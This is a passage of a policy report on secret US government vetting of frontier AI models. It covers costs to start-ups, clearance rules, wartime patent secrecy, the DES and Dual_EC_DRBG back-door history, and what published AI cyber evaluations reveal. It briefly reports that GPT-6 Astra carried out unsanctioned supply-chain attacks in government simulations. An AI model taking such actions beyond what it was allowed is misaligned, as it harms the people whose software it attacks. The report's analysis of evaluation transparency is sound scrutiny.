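Tom Chavez looks at the same problem as an investor. He is a founding partner of super{set}, a San Francisco firm that starts and funds AI and data companies. He writes in *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026) that before founding a company he has to work out why the time is right, which includes knowing the rules for the models it will depend on. He ran data companies while Europe and the United States brought in strict privacy laws. Those laws were public, so businesses could adapt to them, and some new companies made their money by helping others comply. That kind of business is not possible when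 the company and its customers cannot read the rules.

This is a good argument for publication, but Chavez overstates the harm. He says entrepreneurs "cannot function in markets with rules that are unknown", yet he also says super{set} is about to finance two young AI companies and form another. Chavez says secrecy makes it harder to deliver his firm's new software, which sends each task to the most suitable frontier model. But customers who fear losing one model should also be keener to buy a product that can switch between several.

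Protect Democracy chose both witnesses to support its lawsuit for the government's records, so they were unlikely to say that secrecy had not harmed them. They describe what happened to their own companies and what they fear will happen next. Neither gives sector-wide figures, such as how many start-ups lost customers in June or raised less money afterwards. Neither man trains frontier models, so their statements also provide little information about companies that do.

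### When a backup is worth the money

Rothrock is considering moving part of his small team onto a backup system, with models from several suppliers and some that run on Legion's own hardware. Whether this would be prudent or wasteful depends largely on the chance of another suspension.

As a made-up example, suppose a backup costs $120,000 a year and a suspension would cost the firm $400,000. The backup is worth buying if the chance of a suspension in a given year is above 30%, because the firm's expected loss without it is then more than $120,000. At a 20% chance, the expected loss is $80,000, so the firm should go without.

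This assumes that the backup prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only three quarters of it, the chance of a suspension would have to be above 40% to justify the cost. But a firm that a single suspension would bankrupt should buy the backup even if the chance is well below 30%.

The public record does not show whether the true chance is above or below 30%. It contains one suspension in the roughly three years since governments began testing frontier models, which is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any yearly chance from about 1% to about 84%. Even that range assumes a constant risk, which is doubtful because the government had apparently never used this power in this way before.

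Published criteria would help by showing which models are at risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one model in five meets the criteria and has a 60% chance of suspension each year, while the other four each have a 1% chance. The average is 12.8%. A firm that knew only this average, which a real firm does not, would go without a backup and expect to lose $51,200 a year. A firm that could read the criteria would buy a backup only if its model met them. Averaged over the five models, its expected cost would be $27,200 a year, made up of $24,000 for backups and $3,200 for the remaining risk. Publication would therefore save the firm an average of $24,000 a year.

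The government could help smaller developers by promising notice before a suspension, which would not require revealing any criteria. In June it gave Anthropic ninety minutes' notice and its customers none. If a month's warning cut the cost of a suspension from $400,000 to $100,000, the $120,000 backup would not be worth buying at any level of risk, because it would cost more than the suspension.

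The problem is less serious than the example suggests, for two reasons. Firms have other reasons to keep a backup, since suppliers also have outages, raise prices and retire old models, so only part of the $120,000 pays for protection against the government. Published criteria would also still leave firms with some guesswork if officials could choose whether to act on them.

### Companies that might cross the threshold

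A company that trains its own model needs to know before it sets a release date whether the review will apply to it. If the company takes part, the government may have the model for up to 30 days before even the trusted partners do. A start-up that is running out of money cannot wait a month as easily as Google can. The threshold could also affect how much hacking ability the company trains into a model, and whether it pays for security clearances for staff.

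The EU's AI Act shows how much easier this is with a public threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 60% of the threshold. A developer can work this out before paying for any computing time.

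The NSA's threshold is a level of cyber capability. A company can measure that only after it has trained at least part of the model, and it can't use the NSA's own tests. Still, capability may be the right thing to measure, because computing power is a crude guide to how well a model can hack. A developer can run public hacking tests and compare its results with those of the largest companies' models. If its model is far behind, the developer can be fairly confident that the review won't apply.

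Most small developers are probably in that position, which fits what Axios heard about less advanced companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that lower-cost open models are exempt, and Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the vetting covers only American developers' top products. If these reports are right, the unknown threshold affects very few small companies. It is still a problem for those few, because a company catching up with the leaders may know the least about what will happen when it does.

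Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies working with open-weight models do not know whether they could submit one for review. Some people told her that exclusion from review could help these companies catch up because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others feared that it would push customers towards closed models that appear to have government approval.

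The first effect seems more certain at present. A closed model loses up to a month in the review, and Nolan thinks its developer's own staff may also lose some access to it during that time. An open-weight rival avoids both losses. The approval effect depends on customers knowing which models the government has reviewed, and the government does not publish a list. But a closed developer can announce that it took part, as OpenAI did with Astra, while an open-weight developer apparently has no review to announce. That could matter to a hospital or bank choosing between two otherwise similar models.

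A small company whose most capable model might be above the threshold may come under a review whose terms it has not seen if it keeps the model closed. The exclusion reportedly lets it avoid that review by publishing the model's parameters. The uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to publish them, even though officials cannot recall them afterward.

### Getting a clearance to read the rules

Learning a classified threshold usually requires a security clearance. A company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before its employees can handle classified information. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* quotes a federal regulation that bars a company from applying for one itself. A government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor it. Jones, who writes for a job site for cleared workers, says the Pentagon's security agency handles about 1,500 to 1,700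 applications a year, returns 67% as incomplete, and will not say how long the process takes.

This rule can trap an AI start-up. A sponsor has to show that the company needs access to classified information, but the company can hardly show that it needs to know the threshold until it knows that its model is close to that threshold.

It is harder to say what a clearance costs. The government does not charge companies for the investigation, but they have to pay for security staff and, if they keep secret material on site, for secure storage or rooms. The Defense Innovation Board's *Lowering Barriers to Innovation* (2024), a report by outside advisers to the Pentagon, called the building standards for the most secure rooms "rigid and costly". It also found that only the owners of these rooms could use them, which kept small businesses out of defence research and contracts. It recommended letting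 cleared outsiders share the rooms, but did not estimate what a small firm spends.

The Pentagon has begun to make clearances easier to get. According to DefenseScoop's *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (2026), the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in September that it would sponsor selected start-ups and hold their clearances for more than a year. An official at the security agency said that a faster process for such companies had already cut clearance times to between a fifth and a sixth of what they were. But the scheme is for companies with technology that the military may want to buy, so a start-up that makes a commercial coding assistant might not qualify. Even cleared companies are told only the secrets that officials think they need.

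### Security requirements without the threat behind them

Small firms that work for the Pentagon face the cost of complying with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect the government information they hold. Level 1 covers basic information about contracts, Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), and Level 3 adds protection against the most capable attackers. Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards* cites a Pentagon estimate that the scheme will affect more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, nearly 230,000 of them small.

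A small firm spends an estimated $5,977 a year on a Level 1 self-assessment. The table gives estimates for the higher levels, taken from the Pentagon's rule in the Federal Register (2024).

| Requirement | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, self-assessment, three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2, certification by an outside assessor, three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3, one-off engineering | $2,700,000 | $21,100,000 |
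| Level 3, upkeep per year | $490,000 | $4,120,000 |
| Level 3, assessment, three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |

A small firm pays 89% as much as a larger firm for a Level 2 certificate, although the larger firm may have a thousand times the revenue. About three quarters of the small firm's initial bill goes to outside consultants and assessors, because the Pentagon assumes that small firms lack the staff to do the work themselves. A small firm that needs Level 3 must also have the Level 2 certificate, and the two would cost it about $4.3 million over three years.

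Reaching Level 2 may cost much more than these figures. They exclude the cost of the security measures, because earlier rules already required contractors to have them. A start-up that has never worked for the Pentagon would have to pay for those measures too.

These costs are a poor measure of the harm from secret AI rules, because the CMMC requirements are public. A firm can read them, get quotes and decide whether a contract is worth it. The costs are what a firm pays to be trusted with restricted information, and a small developer might have to pay them if the government shared its AI findings as CUI and required the same protection.

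The firm may lack the threat information that led officials to choose the requirements. Suppose a small AI company has $50,000 left in its security budget. It could spend the money on stopping outsiders from stealing its model, or on checking what its own employees do. A classified report on recent thefts might show which is more urgent, but the company cannot see it. Lacking this information probably matters little at Level 2, because measures such as controlling access and installing patches stop many kinds of attack. It matters more at Level 3, where the firm spends millions of dollars against attackers that the government knows much more about.

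Big companies can have this problem too. Rothrock quotes Anthropic's statement that the government's letter in June "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". By Anthropic's account in The Next Web, officials were worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the company had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor flaws that were already public. Anthropic had people who could spend the next two weeks working it out with officials, which would probably have been much harder for a company with ten employees.

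### What wartime patent secrecy did to small firms

The best-measured evidence on secrecy and small firms comes from the Second World War. In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret. Inventors who disobeyed could lose the patent and, from 1941, face up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. They included orders on inventions that also had civilian uses, such as radar and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

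In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Duke University economist Gross (2022) used this sudden end to study what the orders had done. He found archival records of 8,475 of the secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. His comparison group was about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

He first compared how often firms patented in a technical field before and after the war, depending on the share of their wartime applications that had become secret. Among small firms, defined as those with fewer than twenty patents before 1940, a secret share ten percentage points higher went with a chance of patenting in that field in 1946–50 that was about seven points lower. For large firms the drop was about two points, which could easily be chance. The effect on small firms had weakened by the late 1950s but not disappeared, more than a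 decade after the orders ended.

The result for small holders needs some caution. Those with the most applications kept secret were already patenting less in the affected fields in the late 1930s, by nearly three points on the same scale. That difference could be chance, but it may mean part of the later drop was already under way. Firms may also have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks this explanation is less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

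He tested whether secrecy held back other inventors by comparing patents kept secret for a long time with patents kept secret only briefly. Comparing secret patents with open ones would not have been a fair test, because officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy. An application filed in 1940 might stay secret for five years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Among firms outside the government's main wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940, after allowing for differences between fields and years. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open did not show this pattern. The gap came mostly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original application and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed later inventors' use of the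 ideas rather than prevented it.

Gross found no such effect for firms inside the research programme. This is probably because officials sometimes let them share secret inventions for their government work, as NBER's summary of an earlier version of the study, *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), explains.

Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949. This evidence covers one company in one industry, and someone else may have sold products that did the same job.

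The orders did keep the inventions secret. New technical words from the secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the secrecy ended. The fields with the most orders grew quickly before and after the war, so the total loss to invention may have been limited, but Gross could not determine whether it was.

His numbers do not apply directly to AI, because a wartime order stopped a firm from disclosing its own invention and held up its patent, while Executive Order 14409 leaves developers free to sell and describe their models. His more useful finding is that small firms and those outside the government's programme changed course, while large firms and those inside it showed little effect. That fits the claim, made by both Chavez and Stan, that private access to the rules favours established companies. It gives less support to Chavez's claim that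 secrecy freezes a whole market.

### Exemptions and help for small firms

Lawmakers have often exempted small AI companies from AI rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act also targets the largest developers. The latest federal commitments, from December 2026, involve only six companies, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, and all of them are large.

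The EU goes further by actively helping small firms. Under the AI Act they get priority access, normally free, to regulatory sandboxes, where a company can try out a product under a regulator's supervision. The bodies that certify products must consider a firm's size when setting their fees. Small firms also face lower maximum fines. For many breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore be fined at most €60,000 for such a breach.

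All this counts strongly against the idea that AI rules in general crush small developers. But it helps developers who make models or sell regulated products more than those who depend on someone else's model. A review that covers only the most advanced models would still cover the ones Legion wants to use, so exempting Legion would not help keep Fable 5 running.

Executive Order 14409, as published by the White House, also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". It directed the government's budget office to look for grant money for applicants developing AI tools that find software flaws. Some of those applicants could be start-ups.

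For many of these organisations, tools are more useful than information. A rural hospital with two computer technicians can do more with a program that finds and fixes its weak points than with a classified briefing about foreign hackers. If the help arrives, the hospital loses little by not knowing the NSA's threshold. The order sets no budget for this help and no target for how many hospitals should receive it. It also offers no comparable help to ordinary software companies, such as one that sells drafting tools to lawyers.

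## Risk findings that outside researchers cannot check

Researchers who study the risks of AI models depend on test results more directly than hospitals do, because they use others' findings to help decide what to study next. To check a finding, outsiders need to see the method, the test conditions, the result and its uncertainty, not just the conclusion.

When officials make a claim without publishing their evidence, readers can only decide whether to trust them, though the claim may well be true and the officials may have excellent evidence. If a finding is checkable, readers can repeat the test, look for mistakes in it, or compare the result with someone else's. Many findings are partly checkable, for example when a tester publishes the scores and the number of attempts but withholds the questions.

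### Senator Warner's statement about Mythos

On 11 June 2026 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking branch. The hearing was about innovation and affordability, and the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, one from an industry association and three from research institutes. Rudd was not among them, so nobody at the hearing could ask him what he had meant.

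A named senator quoting a named general is a better source than most public claims about classified work have, but the account is still second-hand. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* reports that Warner was arguing for mandatory testing before release, which gave him a reason to pick a striking example. The Economist quoted him, and social media users soon turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach", although the NSA had reportedly used Mythos to probe its own networks. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, then posted that it would be "a mistake to read that literally" and that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions". His "surely" suggests that he was inferring this and had not seen the test.

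An unnamed American official gave the most specific account to the Associated Press. In SecurityWeek's version, *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, the official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the tests together under Project Glasswing, the company's program for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos so that they can secure important software. Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but could not necessarily exploit them that quickly. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

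Warner described a break-in, while the official described only a search for flaws. Both accounts can be true, since Mythos may have found the flaws in hours and used them later, or people may have used them with its help. Until someone publishes more, the official's version is safer to repeat because the official claimed less.

To judge Warner's statement, a reader would need to know how many systems the testers tried, and whether "broke into" means finding a flaw, running a program or reading secret files. The reader would also need to know whether the testers started Mythos inside the network, what people and other tools contributed, and how quickly a skilled human team would have done the same thing. The statement could describe an unsurprising result, if Mythos started with a user's account on a few badly maintained machines, or one of the most alarming findings yet about an AI model,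 if it started with no access and got past active defenders.

The government has an obvious reason to hide which flaws Mythos found, but that reason hardly applies to what "broke into" means or what kind of access the testers gave the model.

### What the British and American testers publish

The UK AI Security Institute also tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and readers can learn much more from its account, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The hardest test the model passed was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed every step in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

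AISI also reports that testers told the model to attack, gave it access to the network, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill there.

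Because AISI states the number of attempts, anyone can work out how uncertain the headline result is. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. Nobody can do the same calculation for "almost all of our classified systems", because that claim doesn't include the numbers needed.

On 28 September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers used a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. Ordinary customers get the model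 with its filters on, which matters when interpreting the result and means that outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly, even if AISI describes it fully.

The most detailed of these documents is the American agency CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which devotes 21 pages to a Chinese open-weight model. It describes each test, gives most scores with a margin of error, and states the software, settings and token budgets. CAISI first checked its set-up by reproducing two of the developer's reported scores.

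CAISI also publishes the formula it uses to combine many tests into one measure of ability. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

On the scale in CAISI's charts, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance, a model 400 points above it has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. A statistician who thinks this formula is too simple can criticize it and propose another.

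Four of the tests in the report are private, including PortBench, which tests how well models rewrite programs in another programming language. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Keeping the tasks private lets CAISI be confident that no model trained on them, but it also prevents Z.ai from checking them for mistakes. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% on a public coding test, compared with 87.1% for Opus 4.8, which partly supports CAISI's finding.

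The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together in July. They warn that their estimate of its overall cyber ability is less certain than for other models because it comes from a single public test, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. Their report also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI's own report gives it 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9. Neither report explains the difference. It may come from a harmless change in settings, and it doesn't affect the ranking, but an outsider can notice it and ask about it.

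| Report | What outsiders can see | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| AISI on Mythos Preview | Attempts, token budget, average steps, known limits | The tasks and, for most people, the model |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra | Attack rates, and the use of a pre-release model without filters | That version of the model |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Scores, margins, settings, budgets, formula, the public tests | The tasks in four private tests |
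| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Attempts, average steps, the 41 public tasks | The private tests |

Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests. Outsiders cannot do the same for the American models in CAISI's report, because CAISI measured their abilities with some safeguards disabled. The American government's findings are therefore easier to check for Chinese open-weight models than for the closed American models that the NSA's review covers.

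### The reported pause at CAISI

In June it became uncertain whether even CAISI would keep publishing its findings. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that published findings help later researchers, and pointed out that CAISI's earlier work had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

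The pause was either short or partial. NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 report on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 results followed six days later. Both concern Chinese models, although the GLM-5.2 report includes several American models' scores for comparison.

In August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) noted that the administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this and publish "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject, and readers cannot tell whether CAISI skipped the tests or ran them and withheld the results.

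Britain's AISI also delays publishing some findings. In February 2026 it estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. By the time it published the February figure, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded both trends. A company planning its defences from published estimates would have underestimated the pace of progress both before and after that publication.

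### What outsiders did with published scores

On the day Warner spoke, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis based only on public evidence and some correspondence with other testers. It pools about fifteen cyber tests, including AISI's, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

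Some people had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview at hacking. Epoch AI also found that part of the confusion came from there being two versions of Mythos Preview. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Warner also did not say in his statement which version the NSA used.

Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from writing a program that exploits it. The official's account and Warner's differ in the same way. There is strong evidence of a big advance in writing exploits, but only weak evidence of one in finding flaws. Companies with access to Mythos reported a far larger number of serious flaws in April and May, but they had up to $100 million in free computing to look for them. In curl, a piece of software that has been checked very heavily, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

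In June, more than a hundred cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift its directive against Anthropic. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Epoch AI's figures suggest that they were largely right about finding flaws but less so about exploiting them.

Publishing a test also lets outsiders find mistakes in it. Epoch AI judged that about 5% of the tasks in one public test, CyberGym, had descriptions too vague to show which flaw the model should attack. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that probably only 60 to 70% of the flaws in that test allowed the full attack it requires.

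Suppose the NSA's classified benchmark had the same defect, and 35 of its 100 tasks were impossible. A perfect model would score 65, so a threshold of 70 would never flag any model, and a score of 62 would look middling when it was almost the best possible. NSA staff might well notice, for example by asking their own experts to solve every task, but if they didn't, few outsiders could tell them.

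### DES and Dual_EC_DRBG

In two well-documented cases, the NSA influenced a public cryptography standard and kept the reasons for its design secret. The secret was harmless in one case and probably hid a back door in the other.

In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, published a draft cipher designed by IBM. Two years later it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. Anyone could read the whole algorithm, including its eight tables, called S-boxes, which each replace six bits of data with four. But neither IBM nor the NSA, which IBM had consulted, would explain why the tables contained those particular numbers. Critics worried that the NSA had planted a weakness that only it could use. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but the committee's inquiry was classified, so the critics could not check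 that claim either.

The answer came from open research. In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studies how the results differ. It broke several similar ciphers but did surprisingly badly against DES, and even small changes to the S-box tables made DES much weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, published the criteria for the S-boxes and explained that IBM had known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen them to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the company had kept quiet because explaining the S-boxes would have revealed the attack.

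Critics who said the DES cipher's key was too short turned out to be right, and they needed no secret information to make their case. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows 2⁵⁶, or about 72 million billion, possible keys. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second. It would try every key in 20 hours and cost an estimated $20 million. Officials called this unrealistic. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

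The second case began in 2006, when NIST published a standard with four ways of generating random numbers. Computers make encryption keys from such numbers, so anyone who can predict them can read messages encrypted with those keys. The NSA had promoted one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. The generator keeps a secret number s. At each step it outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of the point sQ and makes its next secret number from the point sP.

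Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number d such that P = dQ. They could take one output and try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing digits until they recovered sQ. Multiplying sQ by d gives dsQ = sP, which yields the next secret number, and from then on they could predict everything the generator produces. Working out d from P and Q alone is practically impossible, so only the person who chose the points could do this. P and Q were printed in the standard with no explanation of where they came from.

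Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, demonstrated this in August 2007. They said they were not accusing anyone of planting a back door. Whoever generated the points could have used a public recipe that left no room for a hidden d, but nobody produced evidence that they had. The generator stayed in the standard, and the security company RSA kept it as the default in one of its products. In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened a standard, apparently this one. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from the standard. Nobody has published d, so the back door is unproven, but few cryptographers doubt that it exists.

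Outsiders examining the DES S-boxes in 1977 and Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007 had much the same evidence: a complete public algorithm, some unexplained numbers, and the NSA's involvement in the design. Suspicion was reasonable both times, but it was wrong about the S-boxes and almost certainly right about Dual_EC_DRBG. Outsiders could not use the NSA's silence to tell the two cases apart, because the agency would have kept quiet in both.

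Outside researchers needed thirteen years to show that the S-boxes were strong and another four to get the explanation. They took about a year to show that Dual_EC_DRBG could contain a back door, but a leak six years later was the main thing that convinced people it did. Mathematicians could make progress in both cases because the algorithms were public. Researchers have much less to work with when an AI benchmark is classified. They can test the same model with their own tasks once it is on sale, and a very different result would suggest that someone has made a mistake, but it would not show who made it.

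### How secrecy could change outside research

Cryptography also shows how researchers working in secret and in the open duplicate each other's work. Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson discovered its main ideas between 1970 and 1974 while working for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Academics in the United States rediscovered them in 1976 and 1977, but GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997.

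Repeating someone's work is often useful in science, mainly because the two results can be compared. If the NSA and a university both build a test of how well models attack power stations, but the NSA doesn't publish its results while the university does, only the NSA can find out whether the two agree.

After OpenAI and outside evaluators published investigations of the July attack on Hugging Face, researchers began working on ways to prevent another. Protect Democracy alleges that these researchers cannot know whether the government's framework tests for the same failure, or whether the safeguards they develop duplicate or conflict with undisclosed federal requirements. Conflict seems less likely than duplication because the framework is reportedly so short.

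Secrecy may also split researchers into those who can see the classified tests but cannot discuss them openly and those who can publish freely but know less. The United States generally gives the clearances needed to see such tests only to citizens, which excludes many people who work on AI in American universities and companies. People with access to its most sensitive intelligence usually have to agree to submit later writing on related subjects for review before publication. An AI researcher might reasonably decide that seeing the NSA's benchmark is not worth years of such review, and the NSA would then miss criticism that might have improved the benchmark.

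The NSA has tried reviewing outsiders' papers before. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society of engineers that publishing research on cryptography might break arms-export rules. MIT, whose researchers had just invented the RSA method of encryption, held back copies of their paper for several months while lawyers looked into the matter. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked academics to agree on a system of review. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended a voluntary system, in which authors would send their papers to the NSA but could refuse its requests to change or withhold them. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the restraints were unnecessary and would damage research.

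By most accounts the NSA objected to few of the papers it received, and open cryptography flourished in the 1980s. This is decent evidence that a mild voluntary review need not ruin a field. It is less clear whether the review protected any secrets. Biham and Shamir worked in Israel, so an American arrangement could not have stopped them from publishing the attack that IBM had kept quiet about. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle, but someone passed a copy to John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

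Nothing public suggests that the NSA now asks independent AI researchers to submit their papers. A similar arrangement would be harder to run for AI, because the field is far larger than cryptography was in 1981 and researchers often post their results online as soon as they finish writing.

There is very little direct evidence that government secrecy has already harmed AI safety research. No public survey or count shows how many projects it has delayed, duplicated or spoiled. Protect Democracy's complaint names no safety project that went wrong, and Budd's letter gives no example of a researcher who needed a withheld report. Griff Bohm gave a sworn statement in the same lawsuit, but a single witness for one side could not show how common such problems are. The closest thing to a documented loss is a small gap in Epoch AI's index. AISI reported that the April version of Mythos Preview had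 completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, but it did not report the average number of steps completed, so Epoch AI had to leave the result out.

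## Incident reports that stay inside government

Other developers can often learn more from an incident report than from a test result, because nobody chose the conditions of the incident. Governments have begun to collect these reports, usually promising to keep them confidential.

The promise of confidentiality makes it easier for companies to be frank, so officials learn more about incidents, but other developers and possible victims learn less. A company that expects its report to appear in the newspapers has a reason to leave things out, or to decide that nothing reportable happened. Officials can seldom catch this, because most of the evidence is in the company's own logs.

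As an invented example, suppose AI companies have 100 incidents a year and report 30 of them if the reports are public, or 80 if they are confidential. If an official summary is a quarter as useful to outsiders as a full report, confidential reporting gives them the equivalent of 20 full reports, compared with 30 under public reporting. The summaries would have to be at least three eighths as useful as full reports for outsiders to do as well. Officials are better off with 80 reports either way, so whether confidential reporting is worthwhile also depends on how they use them.

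### Who must report, and who may read it

California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, already requires incident reports. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU has separate reporting rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Its voluntary Code of Practice sets precise reporting deadlines for the general-purpose models.

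| Rule | Who reports | How fast | Who may see the report | Summary for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; it or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies | Yearly from 1 January 2027, anonymised and aggregated |
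| New York, RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred; 24 hours as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass reports to other government bodies | Yearly from 1 January 2028, anonymised and aggregated |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |
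| EU Code of Practice, same models | Providers that signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | None required |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities; in some cases the AI Office | None required |

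California's and New York's laws both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, as the copies published by CounselStack and the New York State Senate show. The New York bill's sponsor claimed in the Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* that the state's law "expands access to critical safety incident reports" compared with California's. In the final text, any wider access is for other government bodies.

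The yearly summaries will be late and short on detail. A developer that reports an incident in New York in January 2027 may wait a year for the first one. Both states must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summaries go to the governor and legislators, and neither statute expressly requires the office to publish them. But California will probably post its own, because the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in an online register of official reports, has a column for a link.

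### Six weeks to a public account

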